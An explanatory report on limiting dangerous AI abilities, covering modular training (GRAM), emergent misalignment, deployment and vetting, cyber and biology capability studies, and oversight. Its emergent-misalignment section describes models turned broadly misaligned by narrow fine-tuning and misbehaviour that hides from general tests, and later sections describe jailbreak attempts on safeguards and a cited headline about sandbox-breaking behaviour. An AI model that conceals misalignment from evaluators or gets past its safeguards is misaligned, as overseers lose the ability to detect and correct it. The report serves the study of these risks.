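- For texts without a clear label, everything ran and everything learned.

Setting the slice's parameters to zero after training removed most of the model's knowledge of biology. The developer could keep a copy from before the deletion and so have two versions of the model from one training run.

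This method works well even when some labels are missing. Once the slice has started to specialise, even unlabelled biology texts mostly change the slice. An experiment showed this with a model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. In the experiment, 20% of the Spanish, about 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

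In the Wikipedia test, the model needed 350 steps of retraining to recover its knowledge of biology, as many as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science needed. The method made general training about 5–6% less efficient. But these models had at most 254 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend this idea to several subjects at once. Their method is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer of the model has a large core network, which always runs, and a small auxiliary module for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the layer's output is:

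core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + m₃ × module₃(x) + m₄ × module₄(x)

Here x is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no learned router. The label on each training text determines which module runs. The main experiments used these settings:

| Training text | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, plus one random module 20% of the time | Everything that runs |
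| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module every time, and the core half the time |
| Another sensitive subject | The core and that subject's module | That module every time, and the core half the time |

During training, a module is sometimes switched on for general texts so that the core works well with or without one. Letting the core learn from virology texts involves a trade-off. In a test on children's stories, a model whose core learned from every sensitive text did better on the subjects it was supposed to keep than one whose core learned from none, but it also retained much more of what it was supposed to forget.

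When someone uses the finished model, the developer sets m to 0 for each subject that person shouldn't have access to. For example, Roland and colleagues gave a model the opening of a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home. The model wrote that the boy found a small alien when the module for alien stories was on, and that he saw tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

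### What a compute ratio of 0.61 means

Roland and colleagues measure ability by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. They convert it into a compute ratio:

compute ratio = (training steps an ordinary model needs to reach the modified model's loss) ÷ (training steps at which the ordinary model reaches its own final loss)

The ordinary model, trained on all the data, therefore has a ratio of 1. Suppose its training takes 10,000 steps. If the GRAM model predicts alien stories as well as the ordinary model did at step 9,500, its ratio for alien stories is 0.95. If it predicts stories about deadlines as well as the ordinary model did at step 6,100, its ratio for those is 0.61.

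In the story test, GRAM's ratio averaged 0.95 on the topics it was supposed to keep and 0.77 on those it was supposed to forget. The average for forgotten topics rose to 0.86 after a little retraining. On one forgotten topic, deadlines, the ratio was 0.61 when GRAM kept alien stories.

A ratio of 0.61 doesn't mean that 61% of the knowledge survived. Stories about deadlines share most of their words and grammar with other stories, so a model can predict them fairly well without having seen any. A model trained with all the deadline stories filtered out still scored 0.65. Filtering is therefore the useful comparison, and GRAM did about as well, with averages for forgotten topics within 0.02 of filtering's both before and after retraining. An unlearning method fell only to 0.84 and recovered to 0.98 after retraining.

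The ratio can also make a small difference in prediction look large, because models improve quickly at first and then slowly. If loss were proportional to steps^−0.1, a simple rule invented for illustration, a model with a ratio of 0.61 would have a loss only about 4.5% higher than one with a ratio of 0.95. That difference could still matter if the errors were concentrated in words central to the subject. In Roland and colleagues' examples, turning off the virology module mainly hurt predictions of words such as "latency" and "viral" and barely affected predictions of ordinary words.

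### Sixteen versions from one training run

Four modules, each either on or off, give 16 possible capability profiles. GRAM produces all of them in one training run. Filtering the training data requires a separate run for each profile, because a model trained without virology needs different data from one trained without nuclear physics.

| Sensitive subjects | Possible profiles | Runs with filtering | Runs with GRAM |
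|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |

Few developers would want 1,024 versions. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering on only five profiles (the core alone, and the core with each of the four modules separately), so the measured saving was fivefold. They also turned on all four modules together, and the model did as well on virology as it did with only the virology module on.

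A simpler alternative is to train the core first, then add a small set of parameters, called an adapter, for each subject. With one adapter at a time, this worked about as well as GRAM, but performance got worse when the researchers combined all four. Adapters also depended more than GRAM on complete labels. When half the training text had no label, forgotten subjects averaged 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either adapters or filtering.

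### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The more realistic tests used four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language which stood in for a company's private code. Together they made up about 1% of the training text. One model, with 800 million parameters, was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million on each subject. GRAM roughly matched filtering, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed.

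Roland and colleagues then repeated the test at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods removed subjects more thoroughly from larger models. This is likely because a small model mostly learns general language from a physics paper, and it could learn that from other texts. A larger model also learns the physics, so it loses more when a developer removes the physics.

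This is encouraging, but 5 billion parameters is far fewer than the largest models have, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion, GRAM also did unexpectedly well on virology, which they attribute to a change in their training procedure. They haven't tested whether the separation persists through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

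Loss is also an imperfect measure of ability. Nobody tested whether these models could plan an experiment or attack a computer network. A modest rise in loss might make a model useless for such tasks, or it might barely affect its performance.

The retraining test was also mild. It used about 500,000 tokens from each removed subject, compared with the 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. The amount was the same for every model size, so the larger models look more resistant than they would if it had grown with the model. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more text or computing power could partly restore a removed subject, even in a filtered model.

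The hardest problem is that useful and harmful knowledge overlap. Much of what a scientist needs to make a vaccine would also help someone make a weapon. If the virology module contains both kinds of knowledge, leaving it on for the scientist also makes it available to an attacker, and turning it off removes it for both. GRAM makes it less expensive to give them different versions, but the developer still has to distinguish the scientist from the attacker.

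### A missing subject doesn't make a model narrow

All of these methods remove particular abilities from a general model. A model that lacks knowledge of virology can still write software, give legal advice and run a business by email. With every GRAM module off, the core that remains is still a general model. The methods are therefore much better suited to a rule that prohibits particular abilities than to one that requires AI to be narrow.

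### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning usually improves a model at one job, but it can also change how the model behaves elsewhere. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code. The models then gave misaligned answers to a wide range of questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

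*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone doesn't explain it.

A leading explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and later training favours a helpful assistant. Someone who secretly adds security holes to a program resembles a malicious character more than a competent assistant. Training on that code therefore strengthens the malicious character, which affects the model's answers on every subject. A teacher who writes flawed code for a lesson isn't malicious, so training on code written for a security course doesn't have this effect.

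*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a pattern of internal activity that was present before fine-tuning and common to four unrelated subjects. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) also raised and lowered misalignment by adjusting single features of this kind in four open-weight models.

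The form of the training data also matters. Vetter and colleagues traced the features back to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. A company that trains a model on sample conversations may therefore run more risk than one that trains it on plain documents.

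It is unclear how lasting the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that this depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. When the lengths were evened out, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the misalignment varies a lot from question to question. So the phenomenon is real, but a single percentage is of little use for predicting how a given model will behave.

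### Testing the specialised version

Few companies would train a model on deliberately insecure code. A more common problem is that harmless training weakens a model's refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that most well-meaning developers probably don't know this can happen.

Medical training can make a general model less safe. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two general Qwen models with medical versions made from them. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical training made one family of models safer and three less safe, while for MedGemma the effect depended on the model's size.

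A hospital that fine-tunes a general model therefore can't rely on the original developer's safety tests and needs to test the new version. It needs to do so more than once, because Fraser and colleagues found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up could noticeably change the results.

General safety questions may also miss the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes research in which mixing harmless data into the training, or training on it afterwards, made misaligned models look normal in general tests. The models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their original training data. The hospital would therefore need to include test questions that resemble the patient records and conversations it trained the model on.

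## How deployment structure changes the risk of misuse

Developers can't yet reliably remove a dangerous ability from a leading model, so the risk of misuse depends heavily on how they release it. A company can host a model on its own servers, so that every request passes through them, or publish it for anyone to download.

The table compares four arrangements. Claude and ChatGPT are hosted general-purpose systems. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for biology research, is a specialised tool that only vetted organisations can use. Many protein-design tools are also specialised, but anyone can download them. In the fourth arrangement, a general-purpose agent operates such tools for someone who doesn't know how.

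| Arrangement | Who can reach the ability | Skill the user needs | Who sees the use | Can anyone withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted general model | Any customer, except where the host blocks a request | Little | The host | Yes, from one user or from everybody |
| Vetted specialist | Staff of approved organisations | Some knowledge of the field | The host and the organisation | Yes |
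| Downloadable specialist | Anyone | Usually scientific training and some programming | Only the user | No |
| General agent operating downloadable specialists | Anyone with an agent that doesn't refuse | Less than without the agent | The agent's host, if it has one | From a hosted agent, but not from the tools |

The column on skill is changing fastest, and the change is clearest in cybersecurity.

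### Hacking ability that nobody trained for

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was far better than its predecessors at breaking into software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained it to do this. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing software.

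One experiment tested whether AI models could write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that its developers had already fixed in a later version. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to do something the software should prevent. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Using Mythos Preview didn't require much skill. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

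The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a success rate of 73% on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

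In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on whether Anthropic was exaggerating. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, mostly on tests of writing exploits. The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. Companies with access reported far more flaws than usual, but they also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on looking. In curl, one of the most heavily checked code libraries, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

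Building only specialised systems probably wouldn't have prevented any of this. A model made just for programming has to understand how code fails, which is much of what a hacker needs to know.

Anthropic instead gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could start securing important software before similar models became widely available. More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched at the time, so even a few months' head start was valuable.

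### One model with two names

In June 2026 Anthropic released a successor in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November versions still share a single underlying model. They differ in who can use them and in what Anthropic blocks.

| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | All customers | Organisations that Anthropic has approved for cybersecurity or biomedical work |
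| High-risk cybersecurity requests | An older model, Opus 4.8, answers | Mythos answers approved cybersecurity users |
| Most biology research requests | Another model, Opus 5, answers | Mythos answers approved biology users |
| Everything else | Same ability | Same ability |

Filters called classifiers send some of Fable's requests to a weaker model. Anthropic reported at the June launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. The company also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, to help detect attacks spread over many requests.

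The classifiers also catch harmless requests, especially in biology. On a prediction task from gene-therapy research, Anthropic's new models beat dedicated protein models without any training for the task. Anthropic blocked so much of biology because the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A general model can therefore have the risks of a specialised one as well as its uses. Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust.

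Anthropic's business customers can also use Mythos outside the vetting programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks repairs. The product's narrow function provides some of the protection against misuse that vetting provides elsewhere.

Before the June launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. They didn't find one, though AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way round the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

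Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored both models on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

Nobody could have cut off access to a model that people had already downloaded. But the security teams using Mythos to protect software also lost access to it for 19 days.

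### What the safeguards hold back

In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at hacking, to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers. The company relies on refusals and monitoring to limit misuse, with stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. In OpenAI's tests, which used jailbreaks to request forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

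A determined attacker will try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why a host needs to detect repeated attempts as well as refuse them. When the model runs on the attacker's own computer, there is no host to detect them.

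AISI has since measured what these models can do with the safeguards off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. AISI told each model to take control of the research department's systems and gave it no other help.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
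|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would manage this. But the test was easier than AISI intended because a setup error let the models reach internal servers from the start. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as calling this a position of "assumed compromise". One important Windows protection was off, and no security staff were watching for intruders. The results therefore don't show that the models could break into a well-defended company unnoticed. But AISI regards them as a minimum, because the models might do better with a larger budget or a human guide.

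At $168 per success, cost is hardly a barrier, and the model supplies most of the skill. The main remaining protection for these hosted models is the safeguards that AISI turned off, so it makes sense that Anthropic is treating safeguards as the limit on what it can sell. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models on 30 November. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the pause will last until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard.

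One company's safeguards matter less once another company publishes an equally capable model. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. It may not stay at four to seven months, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview.

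Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the Zero Energy results during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. If so, restricting the hosted models gives defenders between a few weeks and about a year to prepare.

### Biological tools that anyone can download

Much specialised AI for biology is already public. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

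The survey examined 57 leading tools in detail, and 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the tools it classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. It found no correlation between a tool's potential usefulness for causing harm and how easy it was to obtain, so developers don't seem to have been restricting the riskier ones.

Until recently, specialised tools were hard to use, which gave some protection against misuse. A user had to pick the right tool, prepare the data, write some code and interpret the output. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that general agents could take over these steps. An agent combined with a tool might then be more dangerous than tests of either alone would suggest. The combination could let beginners use existing tools and let experts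 attempt things that were previously impractical.

The same combination of a general-purpose model and specialised tools is valuable in medicine. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, working with protein-design tools and no human help, matched or beat skilled human operators at part of the drug-design process. Nine of the 14 proteins in the study yielded strong candidates for further work.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents built on seven models handle biological tools in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study from the research organisation RAND. Many of the agents scored about 80% on questions that asked which tool performs a given function. All the agents did worse when the question described a realistic project and left them to work out which function it needed. Refusals explain part of the drop, but even models that answered nearly everything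 did worse.

RAND then had the agents operate two tools on simple tasks. The agents could often complete the tasks, but most weren't consistent, and many failures came from mishandling data. Giving an agent more biological detail didn't reliably help. A knowledgeable user therefore can't easily predict what information an agent needs, which is a modest obstacle to misuse for now.

### SecureBio's test

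The nonprofit SecureBio tested AI models on a longer piece of work. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) divided a protein-design project with possible harmful uses into one planning task and eight practical ones, and withheld the sensitive details from publication. Each of 15 models tried every task ten times, with scores ranging from 0 to 1. Eleven human experts did three of the tasks without AI help.

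Seven models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, refused everything. The table gives average scores for some of the others.

| | Planning the project | Running a design tool | Choosing the best designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2 (open-weight) | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open-weight) | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

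The best hosted models beat the experts at planning and choosing designs, and Claude Sonnet 4 equalled them at running the tool. But success at separate tasks doesn't guarantee success on the whole project. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on all eight practical tasks. It scored perfectly every time on four of them, and 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% of the time on the others. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying these rates to estimate success on the whole project, which gives about 2.7%.

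A person who checked the agent's work and repeated failed steps would do better than that. But each task that depended on earlier ones began with the correct answers to them, which a real user wouldn't have.

The open-weight models were weaker, partly because they often stopped before using any tools. Excluding those runs, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.96 and 0.97 at running the design tool, above the experts. These scores are uncertain because they are probably based on only about five runs for Kimi and three for DeepSeek. Still, a tendency to stop early seems easier to fix than a lack of skill, and anyone can modify an open-weight model.

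Four other Claude models refused every task that Claude Sonnet 4 attempted, so a host's protection against misuse is only as good as the most permissive model it still offers.

Developers of biological tools could try to protect the tools themselves. RAND researchers found that barriers built into the tools are ineffective against today's AI agents (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*). Developers could also filter a tool's training data, but AISI found in October 2026 that the effects of filtering may not survive further training in open-weight protein models.

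### Does AI help beginners do more?

Unlike tests of agents, which measure what the AI can do, uplift studies measure how much better people do with its help. Early results were reassuring. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 people in which access to GPT-4 improved answers to questions about biological threats at most mildly compared with the internet alone, and the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

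Newer models help much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

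A ratio like this can describe very different scores. If the internet group had answered 5% of questions correctly, the AI group would have got about 21%, and if the internet group had got 20%, the AI group would have got 83%.

In a study published in February 2026, models working alone often did better than beginners using them. This matters for deployment structure because an agent that does the whole job removes the beginner, whose involvement often lowered performance. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Anthropic introduced Fable's broader biology filters four months after the study came out.

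In a laboratory study, the research nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. They had eight weeks to complete basic molecular biology tasks with harmless materials. On the study's main measure, 5% of the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with 7% of the internet-only group.

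That is a difference of about one person, so the trial can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Active Site estimates that AI multiplied the average beginner's success by a factor between 0.69 and 2.4. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%), but worse on assembling DNA (16% against 18%). Safety filters can't explain the weak result, because the models ran without them.

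The two studies are compatible. A language model can supply knowledge and analysis, but a beginner still has to learn to handle cells and notice when something has gone wrong. These practical barriers are smaller than people think, according to a later analysis that Chan and colleagues mention, and the models in Active Site's trial are now more than a year old. For now, the evidence that AI gives beginners dangerous abilities in biology is much stronger for design and analysis than for laboratory work.

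### GPT-Rosalind and trusted access

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for research in biology and drug discovery. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) explains that only organisations can apply. They must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff in a secure environment. At first only business customers in the United States were eligible, but in September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

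GPT-Rosalind performs somewhat better than OpenAI's general models. Its first version beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 research tasks in one benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* compares a later version with GPT-5.5.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 25.1% | 27.5% |
| Long analyses in genomics | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| Advice on real laboratory work | 55.8% | 63.2% |

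Rosalind also used 31% fewer tokens on the genomics test, so it should work faster. Its only large gain is on laboratory advice, the area where beginners in Active Site's trial struggled most. But scoring well on written questions about experiments doesn't show that a model can guide someone through one.

These gaps are small, so someone who fails OpenAI's vetting can still use a general model that is nearly as good at biology. OpenAI also lets all its users connect its general models to the same collection of more than 50 scientific databases and tools. If Rosalind's only advantage is a few percentage points, keeping it from the public does little to prevent misuse unless the general model refuses dangerous requests.

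Vetting achieves more when the public version blocks an ability altogether, as Fable does with most biology. Passing the checks would then give a researcher much more capability, but it would do the same for an impostor. Trusted access also doesn't stop an approved employee who intends harm. Chan and colleagues point out that insiders are a distinct risk because they can bypass verification and monitoring.

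### Keeping abilities together or apart

The main worry about a hosted general model is that one failure could expose everything it can do. Suppose a company hosts four dangerous abilities, and each safeguard has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. The company could put all four abilities in one model behind one safeguard, or split them across four hosted systems whose safeguards fail independently.

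| | One model | Four separate systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of abilities exposed per year | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Chance that at least one gets out | 2% | 7.8% |
| Chance that all four get out | 2% | About 1 in 6 million |

Separating the abilities makes small failures more common and the worst one extremely rare, but it doesn't reduce the average number of abilities exposed. This is worthwhile if the abilities are much more dangerous in combination, for example if an attacker needs several of them for one plan. If each is equally dangerous by itself, separating them is about as risky as keeping them together.

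Real systems are somewhere in between. Anthropic has separate safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and in June it planned to give vetted biologists a version with only the biology safeguards lifted. A trick that fools one filter may therefore fail against another, but a universal jailbreak would defeat them all. Theft would be worse, because someone who stole the model's parameters could run it without any filters and Anthropic couldn't switch it off. The company has been moving its most sensitive models to more restricted computers for this reason.

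The calculation leaves out downloadable specialists because they have no comparable safeguard that could fail. Their abilities are public from the day of release. Each tool makes abilities in only one field available, which is an advantage, but a developer who misjudges the danger can't take the tool back. Keeping abilities in separate tools also helps less when a general agent can operate all of them.

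As long as the best agents are hosted, their hosts can watch for misuse. The Frontier Model Forum recommends looking for warning signs across an agent's tool calls, code and use of data, because each message may look harmless on its own. Hosts can't do this when people use capable open-weight agents instead.

For hacking, hosting the strongest models and vetting users who want them unfiltered looks like the best of these arrangements, though the advantage may last only months. Narrower models wouldn't help much, because hacking ability comes with being good at programming. Developers have more choice in biology, where they could host the few most dangerous tools for vetted users and leave the rest open. However, the Forum warns that agents may learn to approximate a restricted tool from published papers.

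Biology also has a checkpoint that doesn't depend on who runs the AI. A design is harmless until someone makes the molecule, and most people would have to order the DNA from a company, which can screen the order for dangerous sequences. Older screening mostly looks for similarity to known threats, so it might miss an AI-designed sequence that works the same way but looks different. According to the Forum, upgraded screening can detect some of these sequences, but it will have to keep improving as the design tools do.

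## How oversight differs between general and specialised systems

People who oversee AI seldom have a checkpoint as good as DNA screening, where a company can inspect a clearly defined sequence before anyone makes it. They have to test a system before use, supervise it while it works and find out what went wrong when it fails. All three tasks are usually easier with a specialised system than with a general-purpose one, though some of the difficulty comes from autonomy rather than generality.

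### Testing before use

A lender can test a credit-scoring model on old loans held back from training. Wang and colleagues identify three properties that make this kind of test useful. It is targeted, because it measures the one thing the developer trained the model to do. It is well scoped, because the lender knows what inputs the model will receive and what the score is for. It is reproducible, because another tester using the same loans and measure should get the same result.

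General models weaken all three properties. The developer trained the model to predict text, but users want it to do other things, so testers have to decide for themselves what to test. They usually pick a broad ability, such as reasoning, and measure it with a set of questions, often multiple choice. A good score on legal exam questions is some evidence that a model could help with a tenancy dispute, but the exam doesn't test whether the model can make sense of a tenant's muddled emails.

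Nobody can list everything people will use a general-purpose model for, so nobody can tell how much of that use a test covers. Results are also harder to reproduce, because one tester may write a better prompt than another, fine-tune the model or give it a search tool. Both results may be correct for the set-ups that produced them but may still not apply to a hospital that uses the model differently.

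Specialised systems are easier to test than general ones, but the difference is one of degree. A specialised X-ray model may do well at the hospital that tested it and worse on images from another hospital's machines. Testers can also overcome much of the difficulty of testing a general model by testing a product built on it. For example, Duke could measure how well Scout answered questions about patients' records, but that is weak evidence of what the underlying model would do if its instructions failed.

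### What building a narrow system forces people to decide

Police forces were early users of specialised AI, for jobs such as matching faces and predicting who would reoffend. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that building these tools made safety questions answerable, whether or not the developers were thinking about safety.

Suppose a force wants a model that predicts reoffending. Its developers have to:

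1. Define the task. They have to decide, for example, whether reoffending means an arrest or a conviction, and within how many years.
2. Collect records of past cases with known outcomes. Other people can then check who is missing from the records, or whose treatment by the police has distorted them.
3. Choose a measure of error, because training works by reducing it.

An auditor can compare a risk-scoring model's error rates across ethnic groups and find, for example, that it wrongly labels 20% of one group as high risk and 10% of another. The auditor can also change one input, such as age, and see how much the score changes.

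Suppose an officer pastes a case file into a general model and asks how much of a risk the person poses. This takes a minute, and nobody has to define the task, collect data or choose a measure. The answer may be several paragraphs long, and it could mislead by leaving out an important incident even if every sentence is true. The model might describe one person as "aggressive" and someone from another ethnic group who behaved similarly as "distressed", and an error rate wouldn't capture that difference. The officer can ask the model for its reasons, but Relins and Birks cite research showing that the reasons models give often don't reflect what determined their answers.

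Relins and Birks concede that narrow tools have also failed in criminal justice. But those tools were slow and expensive to build, so there were few enough for auditors to keep up with. A general model can be put to a new use in the time it takes to write a prompt. It is also hard to restrict such models to low-stakes work. An incident summary looks like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may rely on it to decide whether someone needs protection.

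The paper goes too far when it says accuracy can't be quantified for general models. The force could ask a general model for a yes-or-no prediction on 1,000 old cases and count the errors, as it would with a narrow tool. Measuring the quality of a summary is harder, but Duke managed to run a randomised trial of Scout. The paper's stronger claim is that general models make this testing optional. A force can start using one without doing any, and may then find the tool hard to give up.

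Relins and Birks recommend that police prefer a narrow tool whenever they can build one. They also want forces to pause operational use of general models until researchers have developed tests for particular police tasks and gathered enough evidence from them. The pause would cover any product that contains a general model, however narrow the product looks. This is a heavy restriction on uses that a force could test fairly easily, such as sorting reports into fixed categories.

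### Too many sequences to try

Agents are harder to test than models that only answer questions. If an agent takes three steps and can use any of ten tools at each one, it can follow 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 different sequences. The table shows how quickly the number of sequences grows, and how long it would take to try each one once at a minute each.

| Steps | Sequences with ten tools | Time to try them all | Sequences with four tools |
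|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 17 hours | 64 |
| 6 | 1 million | Nearly 2 years | 4,096 |
| 10 | 10 billion | About 19,000 years | About 1 million |

The real number is far larger, because an email tool, for example, can send any message to anyone. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this follows from what agents are for. People use them to avoid writing out every step in advance, so nobody can list every way they might go wrong.

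Testers can't try an X-ray model on every possible image, so they use a sample. This works reasonably well because next month's X-rays will look much like last month's. A representative sample of an agent's actions is harder to get, because they depend on what users request, what the agent finds and what it has already done. Testers can still try typical jobs. Software can also block every sequence of actions that breaks a rule, such as never sending an email after opening a medical record, without anyone having to test them all.

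### What a person can check

Because tests can't cover everything, many organisations have a person supervise the system while it works. How much that person can do depends on what the system produces.

| Output | Fairly easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| A risk score | Whether it fits what the person knows about the case | Why the model gave this score |
| A long summary | Whether a statement appears in the source | What the summary left out |
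| A chain of actions | Whether the plan and the result look reasonable | What happened in between |

A reviewer can assess a score without repeating the model's work. A police officer who knows that someone has just found a job and moved away from old associates can weigh that against a score whose error rate the force has measured. But people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), so this kind of review isn't reliable either.

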